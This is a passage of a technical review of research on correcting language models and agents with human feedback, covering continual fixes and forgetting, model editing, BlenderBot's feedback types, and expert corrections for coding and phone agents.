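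The table shows the results after the whole sequence of fixes. The loss is the net percentage by which the model's score on the 3,600 examples fell.

| Model and training | Fixes still right at the end, no replay | Loss without replay | Loss with random replay | Loss with forecast replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, all weights | 90.4% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | 67.4% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
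| FLAN-T5 780M, all weights | 82.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 78.3% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

More than 95 percent of the fixes worked immediately after training, but later fixes undid many of them. By the end of the sequence, the smaller FLAN-T5 with LoRA got almost a third of the targeted examples wrong. Damage to other answers also built up. A single fix lowered the FLAN-T5 models' scores by at most 0.15 percent, even at a learning rate ten times higher than in the sequence, but it lowered BART0's score by 8 percent at that higher rate.

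These net figures probably understate the disruption, because an answer that becomes right cancels one that becomes wrong. Jin and Ren report that a fix broke between 1 and 10 percent of examples, depending on the setting. A product team would care about each of those, since improvements for other users don't help someone who used to get a right answer.

The last column of the table depends on a forecast. Jin and Ren trained a small model to predict whether learning a given correction would make the language model get a given old example wrong. The small model turns the correction and the example into lists of numbers and takes their dot product, much as the theory does with gradients but with far less computation. It also considers how often earlier fixes caused errors on the same example. They scored the forecasts with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a forecast catches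 most of the real losses and raises few false alarms.

The forecasts were mediocre, with an F1 of 67 for BART0 and between 43 and 52 for the FLAN-T5 settings in the table. Just flagging the examples that earlier fixes had often broken scored 56 for BART0 and between 41 and 48 for FLAN-T5, so much of what can be predicted is which answers break easily, whatever the correction. On kinds of tasks absent from the forecaster's training data, its score for BART0 dropped from 75 to 50.

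Yet replaying the forecast examples prevented more than 80 percent of the loss in every setting, without reducing the number of lasting fixes. A rough forecast may be good enough because replaying an answer the model would have kept anyway does little harm. The replay targets were the old model's own outputs, so no one had to write new answers.

A team that retrains in batches could do without a forecaster by training a trial model, running a large pool of old questions through it, and adding the ones it newly gets wrong to the replay data. The team would need to leave the regression set out of that pool, because a model trained on its own release test will pass it too easily.

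The experiments in Jin and Ren show a lot about what a fix breaks. But Jin and Ren measure success only on the questions used for training, so their results don't show whether a fix still works when a question is reworded.

### Simple corrections and harder tests

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, tested generalisation much more strictly. They trained models on simple statements of the right behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", with one example per item. They then tested the models with a whole paragraph that described the country and led up to the name of its capital. A model passed if it gave the right name a probability of at least 20 percent. Other tasks covered company chief executives, recently prominent people and things, stereotypes, the balance between "he" and "she" for various occupations, and the grammar of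 rare verbs.

To limit the damage from training, the researchers also counted a trained model only if its average loss on general web text had risen by no more than a set limit of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent. All the methods penalized drift from the old model. The researchers tried at least ten combinations of settings for each method, because small changes in the learning rate could push a model over the limit.

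Their own method uses an unusual language model called a Backpack, which stores several "sense vectors" for each word and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. For each correction, the method trains only about ten of the roughly 800,000 vectors. The Backpack had 170 million parameters. To improve GPT-J, which has 6 billion, they measured how training had changed the Backpack's predictions and added that difference to GPT-J's predictions, without changing GPT-J's weights.

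Before training, the Backpack passed 29.6 percent of the tests and GPT-J passed 40.2 percent. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over the six tasks.

| Model and method | Cap 0.1% | Cap 0.01% | Cap 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, all weights | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Backpack, LoRA | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Backpack, sense vectors | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J, all weights | 11.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
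| GPT-J, LoRA | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J with the Backpack's changes | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

Under the strictest cap, ordinary fine-tuning lost almost all of its benefit, while the sense vectors kept about half of theirs. These are averages, and results differed widely between tasks. Under the middle cap, LoRA raised GPT-J's success on chief executives from 13.6 to 30.2 percent, but no method gained more than about a point on recently prominent people and things. LoRA also helped with capitals, but GPT-J still failed almost half of the paragraphs about them after training.

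A cap on average loss can't rule out harm to particular answers, so Hewitt and colleagues also wrote near misses, texts that resemble the corrected cases but call for a different answer. One was a paragraph about Japan that led up to the word "Kyoto", to check that the model hadn't learned to name Tokyo every time. Most of the damage was negligible. The exception came from training ordinary models to balance "he" and "she". Some learned to balance the pronouns even where the text had already used one for a nurse or another worker, so they became worse at repeating it.

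### Longer answers and newer models

All of these results date from 2021 to 2024 and are now historical. The models ranged from about 70 million to 11 billion parameters, and most of the test answers were a name, a phrase or a choice between options, so comparing them with a key was enough to grade them. That method can miss errors in longer replies. If a benefits assistant correctly says "60 weeks" but wrongly promises full pay, a check for "60" would count the reply as correct.

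A longer reply also gives the model more chances to depart from the specialist's wording and return to the old error. In a conversation, the decisive fact may be several messages back, or the user may dispute a right answer. None of these experiments tests whether a correction holds up under these conditions. Their checks for damage also would not show whether an assistant had become curt or stopped asking employees where they work.

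*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repairs two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on problems that take several steps of reasoning, though still in a single exchange. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections without help from human experts, changing as little as possible in each wrong solution.

RESCUE first searches the weight matrices for rows that contribute to the errors. Switching these rows off should make wrong answers right and leave right answers unchanged. The search starts from the corrected solutions. The model then writes four solutions to each problem with the chosen rows off, and RESCUE adjusts the choice of rows according to how good the solutions are. Finally, it switches back on any rows that don't matter and trains only the rest, about 1.5 percent of the rows it searched, on the corrections.

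The comparison with ordinary LoRA used mixed sets of errors, one from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and one from MedMCQA (medical exam questions). "Other tests" is the average of eight benchmarks, mostly on common sense, science and mathematics.

| Model and corrections | Test | Before | LoRA | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | GSM8K | 80 | 88 | 91 |
| | Other tests | 66.6 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
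| Llama, mathematics | GSM8K | 73 | 50 | 77 |
| | Other tests | 62.4 | 56.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen, medicine | The collected errors | 3 | 65 | 78.5 |
| | MedMCQA | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| | Other tests | 66.6 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama, medicine | The collected errors | 0 | 65.5 | 81 |
| | MedMCQA | 59 | 57 | 59 |
| | Other tests | 62.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked well on Qwen's mathematics but badly damaged Llama's, which fell 23 points on the benchmark that supplied the corrections. The fall may be due more to the training settings than to LoRA, since Hewitt and colleagues found fine-tuning very sensitive to the learning rate. It still shows that a few corrections can seriously harm a fairly recent model.

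Both methods fixed most of the collected medical errors, though that score includes the questions used for training. Accuracy on MedMCQA as a whole hardly changed, probably because each medical question depends on its own fact, so learning one drug's side effects doesn't help with another's. As in the Vancouver example, a correction can't supply a fact it doesn't contain. Mathematics problems share methods, so correcting one can help more with others.

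But some of the gain in mathematics may come from something other than better mathematical ability. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on the medical corrections, its GSM8K score rose from 80 to 85 with LoRA and to 86 with RESCUE, though it can't have learned arithmetic from medical facts. Perhaps it learned to reason more concisely or to present its final answer in the expected form, and the mathematics corrections could have had the same effect.

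Liu and colleagues also built sets of 100 problems, each around one recurring mistake, such as losing track of a quantity that changes. Gemini wrote the variants. Switching off the rows found for a mistake raised accuracy on its set to between 76 and 95 percent, in most cases from close to zero. After Gemini reworded the problems, switching off the same rows raised accuracy by an average of 15 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. For Qwen's errors with changing quantities, the gain was 90 points on the original wording and 8 on the new wording.

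This is weaker evidence about retraining than it appears, because the reworded test only switched rows off, without training on the corrections. There is also no LoRA result for these sets. The test does suggest that a repair can depend heavily on wording even when the mathematics is identical.

Repairing five kinds of mistake in turn did less damage than the older studies suggest. No repair lost more than 8 points after later ones were made. Qwen's average on the other tests fell by 0.4 points and Llama's by 2, but Llama dropped from 48 to 42 percent on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems.

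### Keeping corrections outside the model

Developers can avoid damage to the weights by storing corrections in a separate memory. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, did this for a model that lists the steps towards everyday goals, such as seeing an alligator at the zoo. If a list allowed driving to come before getting into the car, a user could object, "Get in a car before driving", and a second model turned the comment into an edit. The software saved the comment and retrieved it for similar lists. On errors that had received feedback, comments raised the share of exactly right edits by up to 30 percentage points. The paper's summary gives a gain of up to 7 points on new cases, but its detailed results show about 10. In those results, the share rose from 6.9 to 16.7 percent on 72 lists adapted from earlier ones. With irrelevant comments, only 3 percent of edits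 were right, so the lookup has to be accurate. The 2022 system from Mitchell and colleagues uses a classifier to decide whether any stored correction applies. If none does, the unchanged model answers. The employee in Chicago will still be told 12 weeks as long as the classifier recognises that the Toronto correction isn't about her.

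## BlenderBot: corrected replies compared with other kinds of feedback

Writing a reference reply takes far longer than clicking a thumbs-down button, so a company needs to know whether the extra work is worthwhile. In Meta's BlenderBot project, Xu and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They collected several kinds of feedback on the same chatbots and trained a separate copy on each kind. The comparison is still useful, although the feedback came from paid crowdworkers rather than experts and the chatbots of 2022 are long obsolete.

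### How the crowdworkers corrected the chatbots

152 people proposed 1,108 tasks for a chatbot with internet access, such as finding small hypoallergenic dogs or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then picked a task and worked through it with the chatbot, marking each reply as good or bad. If a reply was bad, they explained what was wrong in their own words and offered one of three corrections: a better search query, the passage in the search results that the chatbot should have used, or a better reply.

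The conversation then continued from the correction, so one failure didn't ruin the rest of the dialogue. The chatbot had to use the new query or passage in its next turn, and if the crowdworker had written a reply, the software treated it as the chatbot's own. In ordinary logs, an error can affect later turns, because an employee who is told "12 weeks" may base the next three questions on it.

The resulting dataset, FITS, has over 14,000 dialogues. The training data from the first round contain 38,523 chatbot replies. Crowdworkers accepted 19,868 of them. For the rest, they supplied 5,179 queries, 6,875 passages and 6,601 replies as corrections, so only about a third of the failures came with a reference reply.

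The two main chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each had about 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot 2 reads the search results and writes its reply in a single step. SeeKeR first writes the information it will rely on and then the reply, so developers can train each step on its own corrections.

### Making use of a bad reply

Ordinary fine-tuning can use the reference replies but has no use for a reply that someone has only marked as bad. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, offered a way round this. They gave the model a second output layer, a classifier that learns from good and bad examples. For every token that could come next, the usual layer gives the probability that it does, and the classifier gives the probability that the text would still be acceptable. The model multiplies the two:

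$$P(x_t) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{good}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the classifier's weight. Suppose the benefits assistant has written "You can take up to", and the usual layer gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "60" 0.3. If the classifier rates them at 0.1 and 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.27, so "60" becomes 4.5 times as likely as "12". But if the usual layer starts at 0.90 and 0.02, the products are 0.09 and 0.018, and the wrong answer, "12", is still five times as likely as "60". Raising $\gamma$ to 2 would reverse that, but it would also increase the classifier's effect on every other word. Labels therefore work best when the model already assigns a reasonable probability to a better reply.

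Arora and colleagues tested the method on a small BlenderBot that tended to answer toxic comments with toxic replies. Human judges rated 107 of 150 replies as safe with the method, compared with 54 for the ordinary model, and a measure of its quality in normal conversation hardly changed.

### Which feedback helped most

Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to the retrained chatbots and judge their replies in the same way. The table shows the percentage of good replies. "Component corrections" means training on the better queries and passages as well as on replies. The chatbot learned from the written comments by predicting what the crowdworker had said was wrong. In reranking, a separate model trained on the labels picks the best of several candidate replies.

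| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Written comments | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Good/bad labels, with reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad labels, with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Reference replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Component corrections | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Labels and component corrections, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Every kind of feedback helped, but reference replies improved BlenderBot 2 much more than SeeKeR, which gained more from simple labels. SeeKeR already gave a good reply half the time, so it may mostly have needed training to choose better among replies it could already produce. BlenderBot 2 gave a good reply only a third of the time and may have needed examples of good replies.

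After BlenderBot 2 was trained on reference replies, crowdworkers' complaints about the reply itself fell from 18.1 to 15.0 percent, but complaints about the steps before it barely changed. Those about its search queries went from 12.1 to 11.6 percent, and those about its use of the search results went from 18.6 to 18.3 percent.

Component corrections cut complaints about BlenderBot 2's search queries to 8.4 percent, but complaints about its use of the results rose to 20.8 percent. BlenderBot 2 has no separate step for choosing a passage, so the corrected passages could train it only indirectly. Better queries may also have contributed to the rise by finding more relevant pages that the chatbot could then misuse. SeeKeR, which has the separate step, improved on all three kinds of complaint.

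Some of the advantage of component corrections may come from having more data, since they added about 12,000 corrected queries and passages to the 6,601 replies. Xu and colleagues also tested each method for statistical significance only against the original chatbot, so the gap between 40.3 and 42.0 percent could be due to chance. The combination at the bottom of the table has a clearer lead, particularly for BlenderBot 2.

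After training on reference replies, SeeKeR gave more good replies, but crowdworkers' average rating of its finished dialogues fell slightly, from 3.52 to 3.47 out of five. The study had no regression set, so it can't show how many previously good replies became bad.

### Tasks the chatbots had not seen

Xu and colleagues tested generalisation on 114 tasks that appeared in neither round of training. They scored the chatbots automatically in two ways.

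F1 here measures word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the reference. It combines the share of the chatbot's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the chatbot's reply. For the Toronto question, the reference is the specialist's 16-word reply. The wrong answer "You can take up to 12 weeks" shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 52 out of 100. A correct answer, "Ontario staff get sixty weeks", shares only two of its five words and scores 19.

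Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss on the reference reply. It is measured without the chatbot generating a reply, and lower is better. SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't comparable. DIRECTOR has no perplexity scores in the study.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2: F1 | BlenderBot 2: perplexity | SeeKeR: F1 | SeeKeR: perplexity |
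|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 9.3 | 20.8 | 12.8 |
| Reference replies | 17.0 | 8.0 | 19.5 | 11.4 |
| Component corrections | 15.4 | 8.3 | 19.9 | 11.0 |
| Labels, with DIRECTOR | 17.6 | – | 20.7 | – |
| Labels and component corrections, with DIRECTOR | 16.0 | – | 20.9 | – |

Reference replies seem to have helped BlenderBot 2 on new tasks by both perplexity and F1, but the two measures conflict for SeeKeR. Perplexity can improve because the chatbot has learned how crowdworkers write, such as how they begin their replies and how long they make them, even if it is no better at choosing what to say. F1 depends on the reply the chatbot writes, and one different choice early on can make the rest differ from the reference. The new reply may be worse, or just as good but worded differently.

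SeeKeR's F1 also fell in new conversations about familiar tasks, from 18.2 to 17.8, although crowdworkers accepted more of its replies overall. The fall on unseen tasks is therefore weak evidence that the fix failed to spread, and the better perplexity is weak evidence that it did spread. Xu and colleagues don't give human scores for the unseen tasks alone, which would have helped settle this. The ranking of feedback types also depends on the measure. Component corrections beat reference replies with human judges but barely changed BlenderBot 2's F1 on unseen tasks.

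### A second round and a much larger model

Crowdworkers also corrected new conversations from the retrained chatbots, which enlarged the training set from 5,592 dialogues to 9,817. Retraining SeeKeR on the larger set with the best method raised F1 on unseen tasks from 20.9 to 21.5, a small gain for so much extra feedback. No one scored this version by hand.

Meta then reused the corrections in BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters. Crowdworkers rated 64.8 percent of its replies as good. OPT-175B, the model it started from, reached 43.0 percent with a few examples in its prompt. Corrections to a small model can help a larger one, which makes sense for search queries because a good query is good whichever model sends it. But *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists many other sets of questions and conversations used in the chatbot's training, so it is impossible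 to tell how much of the 22-point gain came from the corrections.

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States through a public website and planned to retrain it in large batches. Xu and colleagues expected these users to be harder to learn from than paid workers, because many would not bother to write detailed corrections and some might deliberately teach the chatbot falsehoods.

### Having the model write the correction

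An expert could also explain what is wrong and let a model do the rewriting. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* with CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model that writes short Python programs. They call the method imitation learning from language feedback.

Chen and colleagues took problems that CodeGen had failed in all 30 attempts. For each problem, they paid someone to comment on one of the faulty programs, for example that it added up every number in a list instead of every other one, and to repair it with as few changes as possible. Each comment and its repair took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. They trained a second copy of CodeGen on 44 of these examples to repair programs based on comments. This copy then attempted 128 other problems, using only the faulty program and the human comment. Discarding the repairs that failed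 automatic tests left one working repair for each of 78 problems. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the original CodeGen on those 78 programs and tested it on 100 new problems.

| Programs used for fine-tuning | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human-written repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Machine-written repairs from human comments | 36% | 68% |
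| Machine-written repairs from machine comments | 19–25% | 55–59% |

The paper's summary describes a gain from 22 to 36 percent, but 22 percent is the score after training on the benchmark's solutions. The gain over the untouched model was 10 points. The machine's repairs led human-written ones by only three points on 100 problems, and that lead disappears when the model gets ten attempts. A safer conclusion is that the machine's repairs were as good as the human ones.

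The benchmark's solutions were also correct, but training on them made CodeGen slightly worse at solving problems in a single attempt. CodeGen assigned a low probability to more of these solutions than of the repairs, and Chen and colleagues suggest that learning from text close to a model's own output requires less change to its weights. A specialist who lightly edits the assistant's reply may therefore produce better training data than one who writes a new reply.

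The automatic tests matter here too, because only 19 percent of the repair model's attempts worked and most of the training set would have been wrong without them. A benefits assistant has no such test, so a specialist would have to check each rewritten reply. Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on summaries, where a language model had to choose the best rewrite. The results were at least comparable to those from training on summaries written by people.

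### Corrections as half of a pair

Newer models already write fluent replies, and in recent studies the gain from corrections depends heavily on whether training also includes the reply that went wrong. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked people to highlight the parts of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that they disliked and say why. Llama then rewrote those parts, producing 277 corrected answers. Four human judges compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The table gives the models' Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses.

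| Training | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Fine-tuning on the corrected answers | 1377 |
| Preferences between two of the model's answers | 1465 |
| Pairs of original and corrected answer | 1612 |
| Pairs for each successive correction | 1634 |

Fine-tuning on the corrections alone produced no measurable improvement. When each correction was instead paired with the failed reply and marked as the better one, the model gained 229 points over the original, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 79 percent of comparisons. The margins of error are wide, and 277 examples may be too few for ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained on pairs had also gone through that fine-tuning first, so the result supports adding the failed replies but doesn't show that the first stage can be skipped. The training method also needs to be chosen with care, because standard DPO sometimes wrecked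 the model when the two replies differed by a single small edit.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found the same ordering with rewrites based on real users' follow-up messages, where preference training beat fine-tuning on the preferred replies. The quality of the rewrites mattered even more. Gains on two sets of tests were 23.4 and 17.7 points with filtering, but 2.5 and 3.3 without it. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out faulty steps in mathematics solutions without correcting them. Training on the model's rewrites raised its score on a difficult science test from 26.3 to 33.1 percent, although the training material was all mathematics. Jin and colleagues did not compare these rewrites with ones made without the users' hints, so the hints may not account for the whole gain.

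Training on pairs doesn't always work better than fine-tuning on corrections alone, however. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate users who edited an assistant's summaries and emails. They measured how much editing the user still had to do after training, relative to the length of the text. For summaries, the original model scored 0.95. When users had fixed everything they disliked, fine-tuning on their edited versions cut this to 0.54, while DPO raised it to 1.08. When users had fixed only some of the faults, fine-tuning barely helped (0.93) and DPO did better (0.83). Using both losses together cut the score to 0.21 with complete edits and 0.36 with partial ones, and this remained the best method for summaries when a different language model simulated the user. For emails, DPO beat fine-tuning with both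 kinds of edit. A specialist's full reference reply resembles a complete edit, so these results support fine-tuning on it, but a team that has also kept the failed replies has good reason to try using both losses.

A model can also learn from users' complaints without anyone writing a new reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how it changes the probability of each token in the original reply. Training then raises the probability of the tokens that became more likely and lowers that of the others. After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, including one of general knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B got better at following instructions but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025),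 in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about. Using the content of the complaint produced better training data for short questions but not for long, complex ones.

Many of these newer scores come from automated judges, which can miss the error a user corrected. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without a user's feedback. For revisions by the stronger of the two models, the judge preferred the fixed answer just 55 percent of the time in cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error.

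## Software and phone agents: correcting the step where the failure began

The benefits assistant's mistake was a single message, but an agent (a language model that operates software) may take dozens of steps to finish a task. It might open a file, run a command or tap a button, then read the result before choosing the next step. When a run fails, its last steps are often sensible responses to a situation that an earlier mistake created, so developers have to decide which step to correct.

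### Why perfect runs are not enough

Imitation learning trains a model on runs in which an expert did everything right. Because the expert never makes the learner's mistakes, these runs don't show how to recover from them.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a learner to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its runs never showed Mario pressed against one. The learner often ended up in that position and stayed there, and training on more of the program's runs didn't help because they didn't contain it either.

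Researchers call this mismatch between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift. It makes errors compound in long tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and, after its first mistake, gets every later step wrong. On average, it will get about 11 steps wrong in a 50-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately each time, the averages would be 0.5 and 1. In general, with $T$ steps and an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's path, the extra errors can grow in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$, compared with $T\epsilon$ for a learner that recovers quickly.

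Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on expert runs and then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then trains on these labels together with the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, a learner trained by ordinary imitation kept falling off the track however many laps it learned from. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the learner never fell off.

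DAgger's theoretical advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. If an agent has bought the wrong train ticket, even an expert may be unable to correct the mistake, and the advantage can disappear.

The quadratic growth is also a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitation with a logarithmic loss, the kind used in fine-tuning. For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, it derives an error bound that shrinks as the number of expert runs grows and does not include their length. How much covariate shift affects a real agent therefore has to be measured.

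### Handing a coding task to an expert partway

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the histories of an expert model's runs at fixing software bugs with those of two student models already trained to imitate it. The gap between expert and students narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that. However, the measure also counts differences between equally good approaches to a bug as part of the gap.

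In on-policy expert corrections, the student model works on a bug until a randomly chosen turn, at most the thirtieth, and then the expert model takes over and finishes the task. The expert receives the history so far, reformatted to suit it, but isn't told that another model produced it.

In one run, the bug was that yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, ignored a user's list of files to skip. The student spent 29 turns rereading the same few source files in small pieces. The expert then read the rest of the relevant file and found that the code accepted a single piece of text but not a list. It reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix.

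With plain DAgger, the expert would instead supply one action at every turn. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer explains that this makes the expert reprocess the history each time, and that developers can't run a project's tests on a single action. A finished run produces a patch, which they can test.

Lauffer and colleagues discarded every run whose patch failed any test, and every run in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row. In the remaining runs, they computed the loss only on the expert's turns, including its written reasoning. The student's turns and the computer's output served as context.

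They tested the method on two student models, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the expert for the larger student, and another 32-billion-parameter model was the expert for the smaller one. The table shows the larger student's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. "Handovers" are runs that the student started and the expert finished.

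| Further training of the 32B student | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 handovers and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handovers and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Handovers, with loss on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Handovers, without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The larger student resolved 23 more issues when handovers replaced half of the expert's full runs and the total number of runs stayed about the same. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (ICML 2026) reports this in its abstract as a relative gain of 13 percent, compared with 14 percent for the smaller student. The best 7B model resolved 20.8 percent of the issues, so its gain over ordinary imitation was probably between two and three percentage points. That gain is uncertain because,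 with 500 issues, each score has a standard error of about two points.

Scores also depend on the test setup. SWE-smith-LM-32B, an earlier model trained on about 5,000 full expert runs, resolved 36.4 percent of tasks when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. Its developers had reported 40.2 percent, slightly more than the best result in the table.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, produced larger differences. Training on the student's turns as well eliminated nearly all of the 32B model's gain. This makes sense given runs like the one on yamllint, where such training would have reinforced 29 turns of aimless reading. The 7B model scored 17 percent on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of issues, with or without the student's turns. But without the repetition filter it fell to 11 percent, below the 13.3 percent it had scored before this training. The filter had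 removed only about 8 percent of its runs, all of which had passed their tests. A run that passes its tests can therefore still be poor training material.

Lauffer and colleagues also conclude that the student learns more from later handovers, but the evidence is weak. They trained the 32B student on three small sets that differed in when the expert took over. The student scored 31.2 percent before this training, 31.0 percent after training on the earliest handovers, and 32.6 percent after training on the latest. The difference between the earliest and latest handovers was eight issues.

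It is also unclear whether the student learned to recover from its mistakes, which was the purpose of the method. GPT-5 sorted the failed runs by cause and counted the best model as stuck in a loop, without submitting a patch, on about 10 percent of issues, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on 3,000 full expert runs. The best model did better overall because 49 percent of the patches it submitted were correct, compared with 44 percent for the other model. Handovers may have taught the student more about finding and fixing bugs than about escaping loops.

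### How much expert help is needed

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, asked an expert model for the right action at every turn. In one version, control switched at random between the student and the expert, and the expert took a smaller share of the turns each round. In the other, the student started and the expert finished, as in a handover, but the expert also labelled the student's turns. The table shows the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified issues resolved.

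| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Full expert runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and expert alternate | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Both versions beat ordinary imitation, and alternating worked better than a single handover at both model sizes. Li and colleagues found signs that covariate shift was the reason. As the 4B student trained on more full expert runs, its choices in situations it had reached by itself moved closer to the expert's at first, then further away. With either version of DAgger, they stayed close. On a sample of 100 issues, the score from full expert runs peaked at 20 percent and then fell to 19, while alternating reached 26. The kart-racing learner had also stopped benefiting from extra expert laps.

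Having an expert label every turn or finish every run is expensive. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests how much help is necessary on three kinds of task: answering questions by searching Wikipedia, doing chores in a text-based simulated household, and working at a command line. As in a handover, an expert model takes over the student's run at a random step, but it can stop after a few steps.

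On the command-line tasks, three expert steps per run beat the best result from full expert runs by 5.4 points, with about a sixth as much expert help, though the margin of error is wide (0.4 to 10.4 points). Three steps also beat one by 7.8 points, with similar uncertainty. On the Wikipedia questions, two or three steps worked as well as letting the expert finish and scored about half a point higher than one step. The household tasks needed more help. Even five steps scored slightly below letting the expert finish, though the difference could be due to chance.

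In the test most useful to a team with a failure log, the expert helped only on runs the student had failed. This reduced the cost of the expert's help by 30 percent on the Wikipedia questions and 42 percent on the household tasks. When only the first few expert steps were kept for training, accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of the result from having the expert continue every run to the end, so correcting successful runs added little. Discarding the expert's failed continuations had no clear effect on accuracy, although it left less data to train on.

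### Xiaomi's phone agent: labelling the first key error

Unlike these experts, annotators at the phone maker Xiaomi look for the step where a run went wrong. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary phone apps by reading the screen and tapping, swiping and typing.

Xiaomi collects failed runs from production logs, automated tests and limited releases, and removes names, phone numbers and account details. An annotator replays each run, finds the first key error and records the right action, the type of error and a short reason. Xiaomi reasons that most later errors follow from the first, so correcting them too would take more work without addressing the cause.

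Suppose a user asks a phone agent to put the cheapest self-heating rice in a shopping cart. At step 4 the agent taps an advertised product instead of sorting the results by price, and in steps 5 to 8 it adds that product to the cart and reports success. An annotator marks step 4 as the first mistake, enters "tap sort by price" as the correct action, and leaves steps 5 to 8 unlabeled. The corrected example has the user's request, the first three steps and the screen at step 4 as context, and the annotator's action as the label.

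Developers make the same cut before a failed reply in a conversation. Because the context ends before the mistake, the example teaches the agent to avoid the advertisement but not how to get back from it. Xiaomi therefore also keeps the wrong step in the history and collects recoveries from there. A teacher model scores the agent's actions, takes over after several low scores in a row, and returns control after a limited number of steps. Lauffer and colleagues instead chose the moment of takeover at random. On the command-line tasks, three expert steps worked better than one, which suggests that these short recoveries could add something that a single corrected action can't.

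In other parts of its training data, Xiaomi removes repeated actions from the labels but leaves them in the context, so the agent trains on the step that broke the loop. Lauffer and colleagues would have discarded that step with the rest of the run.

The finished agent completed 72.0 percent of the tasks in RealMobile, Xiaomi's own benchmark of 100 tasks on physical phones, while the best open-source rival completed 33 percent. On AndroidWorld, a public benchmark that uses simulated phones, the agent scored 78.9 percent and the best rival scored 77.6 percent.

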